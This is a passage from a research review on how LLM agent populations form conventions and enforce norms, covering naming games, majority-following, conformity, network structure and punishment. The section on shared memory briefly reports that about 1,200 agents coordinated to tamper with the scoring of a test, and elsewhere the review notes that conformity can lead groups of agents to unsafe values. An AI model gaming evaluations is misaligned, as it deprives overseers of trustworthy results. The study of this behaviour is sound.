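where *N* is the number of agents, *m* is the number of labels in each message and *α* is how far a listener moves after each message. Suppose that *α* is 0.2, messages contain one label, and *h* is 0.01, which makes an undecided speaker choose the favoured label 50.25 per cent of the time. That label then wins about 60 per cent of the time among 8 agents, 73 per cent among 20 and more than 99.9 per cent among 200. Longer messages have the same effect as more agents, because they give a fuller picture of the speaker's probabilities. Agents that react more strongly to each message make the result more of a lottery.

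GPT-4o agents choosing between "dog" and "cat" followed this pattern. The winner varied from run to run among 8 agents but was always "cat" among 800. Tanaka also tested GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with three meaningless labels and up to 32 agents. As the theory predicts, the number of interactions needed for agreement grew roughly with the square of the group's size.

These agents received no points and had no stated goal. Their prompt included only the labels they had heard and the fact that both players were choosing a label for the same thing. The original naming game left open whether agents would converge without a payoff, and here they did. Whether they formed a convention in the strict sense is less clear, because an agent that only repeats what it hears need not prefer to match anyone.

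Tanaka and Flint and colleagues agree that chance matters more in small groups and bias more in large ones, but Flint and colleagues' results don't closely match Tanaka's formula. If a bias leads 59.9 per cent of 3-agent groups to agree on "African", the formula implies about 79 per cent for groups of 10 and near certainty for groups of 100. Flint and colleagues found 72 per cent for groups of 10, and about one in fifty groups of 100 still chose "White". The games differ, so this doesn't refute the formula. A likely reason for the gap is that agents playing for points reinforce whichever word is ahead, so early chance events have more effect on the outcome. Tanaka's model without bias has no such reinforcement. When listeners copy outright, a label that 60 per cent of agents use has exactly a 60 per cent chance of winning.

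Tanaka warns that agreement among AI agents is not in itself evidence of good collective judgement. Ten copies of a model may agree on an answer because they reasoned their way to it, or because the others followed the one that spoke first.

### Whether any word wins

De Nobili and colleagues, whose listeners answered yes or no when asked whether to add a word to their list, studied a step that comes before the choice of winner. They summarised each model by two rates. The first, π, is how often the listener says yes to a word it already has, which is the correct response in the classic game. The second, φ, is how often it says yes to a word it doesn't have, which wrongly wipes out its existing list. With two competing words, a small lead for one of them grows if

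3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

and shrinks otherwise. A listener that never errs has π = 1 and φ = 0, which gives 2. Mistral 7B stayed close to that value however random the researchers made its answers. Phi-3 14B hardly ever accepted a word it lacked, but it often failed to recognise words it had. Its π fell from about 0.75 at the least random setting to 0.30 at the most random, which takes the result from 1.25 to −0.1.

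The theory predicts lasting disagreement below zero, but groups of up to 150 Phi-3 agents reached a single word at the most random setting. De Nobili and colleagues note that the dividing line is sharp only in an infinite population and that the measured rates change during a run. Larger groups might stay divided, as the large Llama populations did with old/young.

This condition treats the two words identically, so it can show that one of them should win but not which one. Chance decides that, as in Tanaka's model without a tilt. Flint and colleagues' table can identify the winner because it has a separate probability for every record, but it needs 1,365 numbers, while De Nobili and colleagues need two.

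### Shaping the model shapes the convention

Above the threshold, when copies of the same model start with empty records and meet at random, every group that reaches a convention reaches the same one, regardless of its history. Whoever shapes the model's responses therefore also shapes the convention, without having to influence any agent after deployment.

Developers could do this by accident. Flint and colleagues suspect that the tilts come from training text, later training and the wording of the prompt, but could not separate these causes. They did not retrain a model to produce a chosen convention, so the evidence for this kind of control comes from differences between existing models. Those differences are large enough that replacing Phi-4 with GPT-4o switches a population from "her" to "his". An ordinary model update might do the same to thousands of agents at once, and a test of the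 new model's first choice could show no change.

Outsiders can also make these predictions, because anyone can download three of the four models and the team obtained GPT-4o's probabilities through OpenAI's ordinary paid service. Once they build the table, they can work out in advance which convention a large population will adopt, and which alternative would persist if something pushed the population to it.

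Anagnou and Salge classify a convention that always turns out the same way as social scaffolding rather than a norm, because it fails the test of multiple equilibria. By that standard, "African" is a norm among ten GPT-4o agents but not among a thousand. The distinction makes sense for a study of how norms arise, but an attacker would care more that "White" remains stable in both groups.

The link between model and convention also depends on which agents can interact. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* tested the same stored probabilities on several kinds of network. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs whatever the network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, the pair she/he, "she" won every run among 10,000 agents that could all meet. When each agent had only four fixed partners,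 "he" won 95 per cent of runs, and every run when the population was 100,000. The outcome was still predictable, but whoever decided which agents could meet had as much influence over it as the model's developer.

Real deployments may also mix models from several developers, which none of these simulations did. The simulated game was deliberately simple too. When Flint and colleagues let agents add short explanations to their choices, groups still created biases and larger groups still became more predictable, but the team has not yet established whether reversals still occur. In the university's announcement of the study, Quadir quotes Baronchelli's advice to test groups across the whole range of sizes, because behaviour can change qualitatively with size.

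## How shared knowledge speeds up agreement

An agent in the naming game learns what the rest of the group is doing from one partner at a time. It should reach agreement sooner if it already knows, or can look up, what the others are likely to say. Shared knowledge is information that many agents hold at once. This is a weaker condition than common knowledge, because agents can hold the same information without knowing that the others have it.

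AI agents can share knowledge in four ways. First, copies of one model have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and different models may have learned from much of the same text. Second, agents may be able to see what the majority is doing. Third, they may be able to read and write a common memory, such as a message board. Fourth, written records of what agents have done may be used to train later models.

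There are good reasons to expect each channel to speed up agreement, but there is little direct evidence. None of the experiments below varies only how much a group knows in common and measures how long agreement takes. One control in a naming game comes close, and the rest of the case is inference from experiments that had other aims.

### Common training

Copies of a model have the same preferences when they first meet. Suppose that two agents each choose one of ten names. The chance that both say a given name is the probability that one says it multiplied by the probability that the other does, and the chance that they match is the sum of these products over all ten names. An agent that says its favourite name 70 per cent of the time, and the other nine equally often, says each of those nine 3.3 per cent of the time.

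| Starting preferences | Calculation | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent has a favourite | 10 × 0.1² | 10% |
| Both favour the same name | 0.7² + 9 × 0.033² | 50% |
| Each favours a different name | 2 × 0.7 × 0.033 + 8 × 0.033² | 5.6% |

With the payoffs of the original LLM naming game, agents with the same favourite would gain 25 points per meeting on average, agents with no favourite would lose 35, and agents with different favourites would lose 42.

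Shared preferences therefore give copies of one model a head start but can hinder agreement in a mixed population, although the harm may not show at first. If half the agents favour one name and half another, a random pair shares a favourite about half the time. Agents match in about 28 per cent of meetings, still far more often than by chance. But they keep the names that work, and most of their successes come from partners running the same model. Both names keep supporters, so the population may take longer to agree or may stay split.

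Bin Tareaf came closest to testing whether shared knowledge speeds up agreement with a control that gave each agent its own order of names. Agreement then took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models, and agents running the eighth no longer agreed reliably. These ratios probably understate the difference, because the study could not detect agreement before the 50th interaction, even in groups that matched from the first move.

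The shuffle removed the common list but not the common training, including the habit of picking the first name. At the same time, Bin Tareaf changed how the program handled unreadable replies. It had been counting them as the first name in the list, and it now replaced them with a random name. The earlier rule may have produced part of the early agreement.

Populations that mix different models sometimes stay split. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) ran naming games with ten agents, ten nonsense labels and a range of small models. Some mixed groups remained divided even though agents running different models met often and the same models could agree among their own copies. An agent could see another model's label repeatedly without adopting it.

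Different favourites may not fully explain this. In some runs the program paired agents with similar preferences, which tends to keep camps apart. Saab and Abdallah subtracted each model's default preferences before comparing agents, and groups still fragmented. However, the subtraction affected only which agents were paired. The agents still chose labels using their original preferences, so those may have contributed to the fragmentation.

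Mixing models can also make agents easier to sway. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents label texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. When the two disagreed, one of them saw the other's label and explanation and answered again. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was swayed 17 to 79 per cent less by other models than by a copy of itself, depending on the task. Llama 3.3 70B was swayed 13 to 27 per cent more by other models than by its copy. How much an agent was swayed depended more on its own model than on the other agent's.

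A firm starting view didn't protect an agent from persuasion either. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for 99.95 per cent of the sarcasm texts, yet it was the most easily persuaded model. A strong shared preference may therefore be easier to change than the 70 per cent in the example suggests. Laustsen and colleagues studied single exchanges between two agents, so we can't tell from their results how long a mixed population would take to agree.

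### A view of the majority

An agent that can see everyone's current choice does not need to learn about the group one meeting at a time. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) tested how agents use this information. They split *N* agents evenly between two opinions, labelled with meaningless letters. A program then picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The program repeated this until everyone agreed or time ran out.

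The agents had no memory and received no reward for agreeing, and neither opinion was correct. The program repeatedly swapped the two labels at random to cancel any preference for a particular letter. The team tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, all released in 2023 or 2024.

The state of the group is a number *m*, the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, *m* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion was close to

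*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. The number *β* is the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority it sees. The same formula describes how atoms in a simple model of a magnet line up with one another.

| Majority force *β* | Chance of picking the first opinion when 30 of 50 hold it | When 40 of 50 hold it |
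|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 60% | 77% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% |

A majority's lead shrinks when *β* is below 1 and grows when *β* is above 1. When *β* is 0.5, a 60 per cent majority attracts only 55 per cent of new choices, so the group drifts back towards an even split. When *β* is 3, the same majority attracts 77 per cent of new choices.

A majority force above 1 still doesn't guarantee that everyone will agree. At *β* = 1.5, the group settles with about 93 per cent on one side. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent breaks away with probability about e^(−2*β*), so a group of *N* has roughly *N*e^(−2*β*) dissenters at any moment. The group reaches complete agreement easily only if that number is below about one, which means *β* must exceed half the natural logarithm of *N*. That threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

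Larger groups need a stronger majority force to agree quickly, but De Marzo and colleagues found that for most models the force weakened as the group grew. At the critical group size, the force is just as strong as the group needs, and beyond that size the expected time to agree grows exponentially. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Poor counting probably doesn't explain the weakening, because the models did about as well on simple counting tasks whatever the length of the list.

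GPT-3.5 Turbo was the one model whose choices did not follow the curve, and it sometimes went against small majorities. But De Marzo says in *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (AlphaGalileo, 2026), a release from the University of Konstanz, that every model tested obeyed the same law. The team also wrote in the 2025 abstract that the critical size grows "exponentially" with a model's language ability, then softened this to "rapidly" in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, the version published in *Science Advances* in 2026.

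The comparison with people is much weaker than the titles suggest. It rests on Dunbar's number, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate, based on the brain and group sizes of primates, that a person can maintain about 150 to 200 relationships. The experiment included no people, and its agents only had to read a list, not maintain relationships. A thousand people looking at the same list might also agree easily.

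The critical size depends on the set-up as well as the model. GPT-4o stalled at around 80 agents here, but in naming games simulated with its stored probabilities, populations of 100,000 agreed in every run. Several differences could explain this. A naming-game agent reads five past interactions however large the population is, whereas the list of opinions here grows with the group. Naming-game agents also earn points for matching, and their shared bias towards one word helps them agree. Those simulations also counted a population as agreeing when 98 per cent of meetings matched, which leaves room for a few dissenters.

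The best evidence that agents agree faster when they can see what the majority has chosen comes from comparing two experiments. When agents see the full list of others' choices and strongly tend to follow the majority, the number of choices each agent makes before the group agrees grows with the logarithm of the group's size. In Tanaka's experiments, where agents heard one label at a time, it grew roughly in proportion to the group's size. If both patterns held, going from 10 agents to 1,000 would multiply the number of choices per agent by 3 with the full list and by 100 without it. GPT-4 Turbo did follow the logarithmic curve up to 1,000 agents, though the team made only one run at that size. But the experiments also used different prompts and models, so comparing them can't show how large the speed-up is.

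### Following for information or for approval

A visible majority can influence an agent in two ways. The agent may treat the others' answers as evidence about which answer is right, which psychologists call informational conformity. Or it may agree to avoid conflict and win acceptance, which they call normative conformity. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested agreed with a wrong majority more often when they were unsure. That fits the informational explanation, since an unsure agent has more reason to consult others, but a test with correct answers can't easily distinguish the two explanations.

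In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of approval and information by using questions with no correct answer, such as whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. To test for approval, they compared a secret ballot with one that showed each voter's name. To test for information, they told the model that the colleagues whose opinions it had heard had already seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting.

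Names on the ballot were enough to make four of the six models conform, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 conformed only when it had a further reason, such as a performance review. Five models conformed more when their colleagues knew the room. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the exception in both tests and hardly conformed at all. Bito et al. found that the two kinds of pressure changed Llama 3.1 70B's early internal activity in different directions, so similar behaviour may have different causes.

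*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) covers cases in which an agent's own information and the group's exactly cancel out, so evidence alone gives no reason to prefer either. Models more often went with their own information in an investment task with little uncertainty, but leaned towards the group in a more uncertain legal task. The legal result only hints at normative conformity, because the models might also have misjudged how much weight the group's information deserved.

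Either motive makes a visible majority more powerful, so agents should agree faster when a record names who chose what than when they see only an anonymous tally. This is a prediction, because Bito and colleagues measured only single votes. They also found that prestige can substitute for a majority. Four models were more likely to follow a speaker whom others had backed in earlier meetings. For three models, a stranger wearing the same colour shirt as that speaker gained some of the same influence.

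Agreeing this quickly is useful when any option will do, but dangerous when one option is wrong. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up preprints suggesting that majority-following can also lead models to adopt incorrect answers and unsafe values. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo warns that individually well-aligned agents can become stably misaligned as a group through conformity alone.

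### Meeting more of the group

Most agents will see only part of a population. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (October 2026), Passaro and colleagues measured how much this slows agreement. They compared populations in which any two agents could meet with networks in which each agent had a few fixed partners.

The slowest case was Alibaba's QwQ-32B choosing between "she" and "he". A population of 10,000 agents with four partners each took 12.2 times as long to agree as one in which everyone could meet. When the same model chose between "Mexican" and "American", it took only 1.3 times as long. Adding a few partners removed most of the delay. With 16 partners each, no QwQ population took more than 1.8 times as long as one in which everyone could meet, and with 256 the difference was at most 5 per cent. GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations also agreed faster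 when each agent had more partners.

Always meeting the same partners slows agreement more than having few partners does. On a network where some agents had many more partners than others, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every meeting but kept each agent's number of partners the same. Agreement typically came 14 per cent sooner, and 45 per cent sooner in the ten slowest cases. When partners are fixed, neighbours can settle on a word that the rest of the population doesn't use, and these local agreements take time to undo.

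An agent's own experience had surprisingly little effect on its success. When the best-connected agents reached a given success rate, the least-connected were usually not far behind, although they had taken part in about an eighth as many interactions. While the population is still divided, an agent that has met more of the others has learned mostly that no word is sure to match its next partner's. This suggests that information speeds up agreement much more when many agents have it than when only a few do.

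Llama 3.1 70B is an exception. For some word pairs, its populations agreed no faster when any two agents could meet, and for others they agreed more slowly. With 200 agents choosing between "less" and "more", agreement took 87 population rounds on average when each agent had four fixed partners, and about 189,000 when any two agents could meet. Giving each agent four fixed partners also ended the deadlock of large Llama populations over "old" and "young", and reshuffling the partners brought it back. It seems a word had to take hold in a small, stable neighbourhood before it could spread.

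Saab and Abdallah tested live models using what they call graph feedback, in which past behaviour determines who meets next. Their program paired agents only if their preferences had been similar in the previous round. Among mixed groups whose agents could remember past interactions, 21 of 126 runs ended in agreement. When the same agents took part in each round but met random partners, 31 did. When the program also spread meetings evenly among the agents, 78 did. Similarity pairing had left some agents without a partner for more than 100 rounds in a row, so they could not learn what the others were doing. A system that routes work to like-minded agents could accidentally create the same split.

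### A common memory

A shared memory could hold past choices, their results or an explicit rule, and a single entry would reach every agent that reads the memory. The 24 agents in the original experiment needed about 360 meetings to settle on a letter. If the first agent had posted its letter in a shared memory and all the others had copied it, one post would have been enough. Agents who could see that everyone read the same memory would also come close to having common knowledge of its contents.

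In the same example, however, whoever posts first decides the outcome, so chance matters even more than in a small group without a board. Old entries can keep a group using a convention that no longer suits it, and a false entry can mislead everyone at once. Agents may also read an entry and ignore it, as some of Saab and Abdallah's agents ignored the labels of other models.

Passaro and colleagues recount that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while they tampered with the scoring of a test. Agents can clearly coordinate this way, but we can't tell how much time it saved them because there was no comparable group without a way to share messages and files.

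Experiments on private memory give some idea of how shared knowledge might affect agreement. In Saab and Abdallah's single-model groups, none of the 45 runs in which agents had no memory of past interactions ended in agreement. When agents remembered the last three or ten interactions, every group agreed at least briefly, but some later lost that agreement. Groups of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B ended in agreement in five of nine runs when agents remembered three interactions, but in only one of nine when they remembered ten.

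Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that the effect of a longer memory depends on the network. In groups of 16 agents, they counted how many meetings it took before the number of letters in use stopped changing much.

| Network | Agents remember 2 interactions | Agents remember 10 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 419 meetings | 615 meetings |
| Centralised or clustered | 926 meetings | 190 meetings |

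The fast result in the bottom row is misleading, because those groups had settled on several letters at once. On both kinds of network, agents with longer memories ended up with more competing letters. An old record of a neighbour's choice slows an agent down once the neighbour has switched letters.

A common memory might avoid part of this problem because all the agents would see the same history. But if it kept everything, it would also preserve abandoned conventions. A board that showed only current choices would resemble De Marzo and colleagues' list, and agents might follow it less closely as the group grew.

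### Records that train later models

Agents leave logs, code, messages and published transcripts, and developers may train later models on some of them. New agents can then prefer a convention from those records before they meet, even if none of the original agents are still running. In the ten-name example, training that raised every agent's probability of saying one name from 10 to 70 per cent would raise two agents' chance of matching at their first meeting from 10 to 50 per cent.

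This channel works only from one generation of models to the next, and it helps only agents that learned from similar records. Two models trained a year apart might have learned different conventions, which would put them in the bottom row of the matching table. A model may also repeat a convention after the reasons for it no longer apply.

Bin Tareaf tested for that last problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, though people often reject low offers anyway. In a changed version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have turned down any offer below 40. Only one of twelve models used 40 as its minimum. Another had no minimum in the ordinary game but adopted one in the changed version, at the level people usually set in the ordinary game. That model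 may have been following published results instead of the rules it was given, but memory alone doesn't explain how most of the others failed.

Naming games can't show how much this channel contributes, because they start with models that are already trained. Anagnou and Salge point out that the researchers did not design the original LLM experiment to find out where the models' norms come from. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with records of a convention and one without, and measure how long groups of each take to agree.

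## How agents enforce norms through punishment, reputation and written rules

Shared knowledge helps agents agree on a name because each of them benefits from matching its partner. It helps less with a norm that requires agents to give something up, because each agent does best by breaking the norm while everyone else follows it. Such a norm needs sanctions, and someone has to be willing to impose them even at a loss to themselves.

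### Axelrod's norms game and metanorms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986 with 20 simple agents. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) rebuilt his model from the published description. Agents take turns choosing whether to defect. For each choice, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, *S*, which is the probability that any given agent will see the defection. The agent knows *S* and defects if its "boldness" is higher. Each agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own "vengefulness", *V*.

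| Event | Agent that acts | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting | +3 | −1 for each of the other 19 |
| Punishing a defector | −2 | −9 for the defector |
| Punishing an agent that let a defector off (metanorms game only) | −2 | −9 for that agent |

One defection gives the defector 3 points and takes 19 from the others in total, so the group is better off without it. The defector can expect 19 × *S* × *V* punishments of 9 points each, so defecting yields 3 − 171*SV* points on average. If *S* is 0.5 and the others' vengefulness averages only 0.1, that comes to −5.55, so even mild vengefulness strongly deters defection.

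But an agent loses 2 points each time it punishes, and agents that don't punish get the same protection without losing points. Every four rounds, the program copies the highest scorers and removes the lowest, so forgiving agents tend to replace vengeful ones. Boldness then raises an agent's score, and the norm collapses. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations ended in three different ways, but he concluded that collapse was the usual outcome. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations.

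Axelrod's remedy, introduced in his second game, was the metanorm, under which an agent that sees a defection and ignores it risks punishment itself. Each of the 18 remaining agents notices with the same probability *S* and punishes with probability *V*, its usual vengefulness, so an agent that ignores a defection loses an average of 18 × 9 × *SV* = 162*SV* points. When *S* and *V* are both 0.5, that is 40.5 points, compared with the 2 points it would lose by punishing the defector. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs.

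Axelrod had not run his simulations for long enough. In Galan and Izquierdo's version, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed. This happens because when hardly any agent is bold, the only defections left are those that almost nobody can see, and an agent that ignores one is very unlikely to get caught. At *S* = 0.01, ignoring a defection costs at most 1.62 points, which is less than the cost of punishing it. Vengefulness therefore declines, and when boldness returns, too few agents punish defections to stop it.

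The result also depends on the payoffs. Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for not punishing and the punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth, which they thought more realistic, since people may criticize a colleague for being late to a meeting but seldom criticize others for letting it pass. The norm collapsed quickly. When the reward for defecting was raised from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost every run. Agents defected more often, so those who failed to punish were caught more often and vengefulness stayed high.

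All this assumes that an agent punishes lenient bystanders as readily as it punishes defectors. Without that link, Galan and Izquierdo expect agents that obey the norm but never enforce it to outcompete the others. Axelrod built this link into his agents, but language models won't necessarily have it.

### Metanorms among language models

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, had groups of seven agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 play a version of the game. Each agent either took a test, scoring about 50 points, or cheated and scored about 30 more. The program then revealed the scores and who had cheated, and the agents took turns discussing them. A speaker could give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent. The prompt set each agent's boldness and vengefulness on a seven-point scale.

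Agents punished most when both traits were high, but ten runs with those settings had very different outcomes. In two of them, almost everyone cheated, and agents who punished cheating were themselves punished because others judged that they had disrupted order. In another two, an honest agent punished a cheat and a second cheat retaliated. Two more runs had no punishment. Horiguchi and colleagues consider the punishment of punishers a kind of metanorm, though it works in the opposite way to Axelrod's because it protects those who break the rule.

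The payoffs make this result less alarming. In Axelrod's game, a defection hurts everybody else. Horiguchi and colleagues list no such loss, so seven cheats would average about 80 points each and seven honest agents about 50. The agents that sanctioned the punishers were therefore defending the arrangement that earned the group the most points. The runs show that LLM agents can sanction whoever tries to enforce a rule. They are poor evidence that agents would do so to protect conduct that harms them, or that they would punish anyone unless a prompt made them vengeful.

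In a further experiment, agents had short written personalities instead of numbers, and the high scorers passed theirs on in slightly reworded form. After 40 generations, the outcome still varied across the five trials. One had a high proportion of cheats, while in two others cheats disappeared quickly and the group stayed honest.

### Reputation instead of fines

Agents can also enforce a norm by refusing to help those who break it. The enforcer gives up nothing directly, but the agents need to know how others have behaved.

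In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents running on the same model play the donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, the program pairs a donor with a recipient, and the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. No pair meets again, so a recipient can never give anything back to its donor. But the donor can see what the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what the agent who received that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

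A simple rule is to give only to those who have given. Theorists have shown that free riders can't beat it if *qb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost of giving, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *q* is the chance of knowing the recipient's record. Here the recipient gets twice what the donor gives, so donors would need to know the record more than half the time.

Refusing to give to anyone who has refused others can discourage agents from holding free riders to account. Suppose B refuses to give to A because A has never given anything. An agent that sees only this refusal will take B for a miser and refuse B in turn, so B would have done better to give to A. Agents can avoid this mistake if they also see A's earlier behavior, which shows that A deserved the refusal. Where reputations are simply good or bad, theorists have found eight types of norm that keep cooperation stable, and all eight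 let an agent refuse a bad recipient without losing its own good reputation. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only one step of the interaction history, cooperation among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew less.

After 12 rounds the richer half of the agents survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, average wealth rose among agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, early gains often ended in a crash. The Claude agents succeeded in only three of five runs. In the first generation, they gave away 50 to 54 per cent of their resources in the three successful runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold of generosity ends in mutual defection, but five runs are too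 few to locate such a threshold.

They then let donors spend resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents ended up richer than before, although they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, or a handful of times across all five runs. The threat of punishment may have been enough, but Claude's results varied so much from run to run that luck could also explain the gain.

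Agents can learn about each other's reputations through gossip as well as from a reliable record. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies gossip among self-interested LLM agents. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), the study found that gossip can sustain cooperation if agents read each other's messages before deciding how to act.

### Whether models that reason more cooperate less

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whether to be subject to sanctions. Seven agents each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and decided how many to put into a common pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally. With all seven in one group, each token an agent contributed returned only 1.6/7 = 0.23 tokens to that agent, so keeping it was always more profitable. But if everyone contributed everything, each would end up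 with 32 tokens instead of 20.

Before contributing, agents joined either a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 more tokens and could spend one to give another member a token or take three from them. The researchers compared the results with those of a 2006 experiment on people.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments for each reward |
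|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The last two are reasoning models from OpenAI, which work through a problem at length before answering. The o1-mini agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of cases, and one explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Llama agents contributed as much as people did but hardly ever punished.

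Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether models that prefer rewards understand deterrence. A simpler explanation for the Llama and GPT-4o models is that none of their agents ever gave as little as 5 tokens, so the worst offence never arose. *Outraged AI* (2025) tested the question more directly by making the model a bystander who watches one player divide money with another and can pay to punish an unfair split. Each model faced six kinds of split, with ten prices for punishing. According to its subtitle, models "prioritise emotion over cost in fairness enforcement".

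These results come from older models, dating from 2024 and early 2025, and two of the reasoning set-ups had only one run each. Even among these models, reasoning did not always produce free riders. Agents using o3-mini on its medium setting always gave more than 5 tokens, and they mostly settled on a fixed contribution of about half their tokens.

More recent findings are mixed. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, describes a 2026 benchmark by Affonso that tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates differed by a factor of 48 between models, and models defected in the last round when the game had a known end. By contrast, in Teo's own experiments, small models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family did not defect in the final round, even though the prompt had announced it. Their contributions to a common pot held steady or rose over ten rounds, whereas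 people's contributions usually fall.

Teo's explanation is that the models recognise what kind of game they are in, pick a level of cooperation to suit it and then stick to it. If he is right, this is a serious problem for enforcement, because a sanction works only on an agent that changes its behaviour in response. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the much stronger models of late 2026 are as rigid.

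### Learning a norm by watching who gets punished

Researchers can watch enforcement develop from scratch in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from rewards. These agents start with no knowledge of punishment, whereas language models have learned about it from text before they play any game.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn what their group disapproves of. An agent shows disapproval by firing a beam that hurts whoever it hits. Not firing when someone is in range counts as approval. Every agent can see a record of all these decisions and what the deciding agent could see at the time.

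Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agents also have a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punishes. As a result, if a few agents happen to punish the same behaviour early on, the others learn to expect it and join in, which makes the pattern easier to learn. In two tasks where agents did better by working together, groups of these agents free-rode less and earned more per agent.

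Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to drivers honking at one another. A self-driving car with access to a shared database of honks could learn the customs of a new city without anyone programming them in. It would learn just as well from mistaken or forged honks, because the classifier predicts what the group punishes and does not separately test whether the behaviour does any harm.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation in which pointless rules turned out to be useful. Agents earn 4 points for each berry they eat. One of the 24 berry types is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent starts to earn only 1 point per berry. The delay makes it hard for the agent to work out which berry caused the drop.

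A taboo on the poisonous berry helps because the penalty comes sooner than the illness. When an agent breaks the taboo, the others see it change colour. If another agent hits it with a beam, the offender loses 35 points and the punisher gains 15. An agent that hits an innocent one loses 20. If a share *p* of an agent's hits land on offenders, it gains an average of 15*p* − 20(1 − *p*) points per hit. This is positive only if *p* is above 57 per cent, so unskilled agents lose points by punishing.

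Some groups also had a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Agents in these groups learned to punish and to comply faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of training, because the extra rule gave them more violations to practise punishing. Similarly, Galan and Izquierdo's metanorm lasted longer when temptation was greater because agents had to keep enforcing it.

Neither experiment solves Axelrod's problem of why an agent would take on the burden of punishing others. Vinitsky and colleagues built the motivation to punish into their agents, and Köster and colleagues rewarded theirs for punishing. Designers of real systems could do either. But agents that have become good at enforcing one arbitrary rule may well be good at enforcing another, no matter who introduces it.

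### Rules that agents write down

LLM agents can also put norms into words. In 2024, Ren and colleagues proposed an architecture in which agents write norms down, spread them to one another and check them. A newcomer can read a written norm such as "do not smoke indoors" instead of inferring it from who gets punished, and an agent can compare a plan with the text before acting. Other designers have added a second language model that checks an agent's replies against social expectations. Anagnou and Salge see promise in such designs for aligning agents, but point out that these designs show what designers put in, and little about the norms agents would produce by themselves.

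A written rule also needs someone to enforce it. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules produced by an evolutionary process with rules that LLM agents agreed on by deliberating, and the two can be very different. In a common-pot game, the evolved rule assigned enforcement to every agent, telling each to spend one of its own tokens on punishing any player who had put in less than 10 in the previous round.

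The deliberated rule required everyone to contribute at least 1 per cent of their wealth and stated that shortfalls would be "automatically adjusted". Nothing in the simulation made any such adjustment, so agents read the rule and decided whether to comply. A group like this could have elaborate written rules but no norm, if a norm requires that agents react to those who break it.

### Do agents on Moltbook correct each other?

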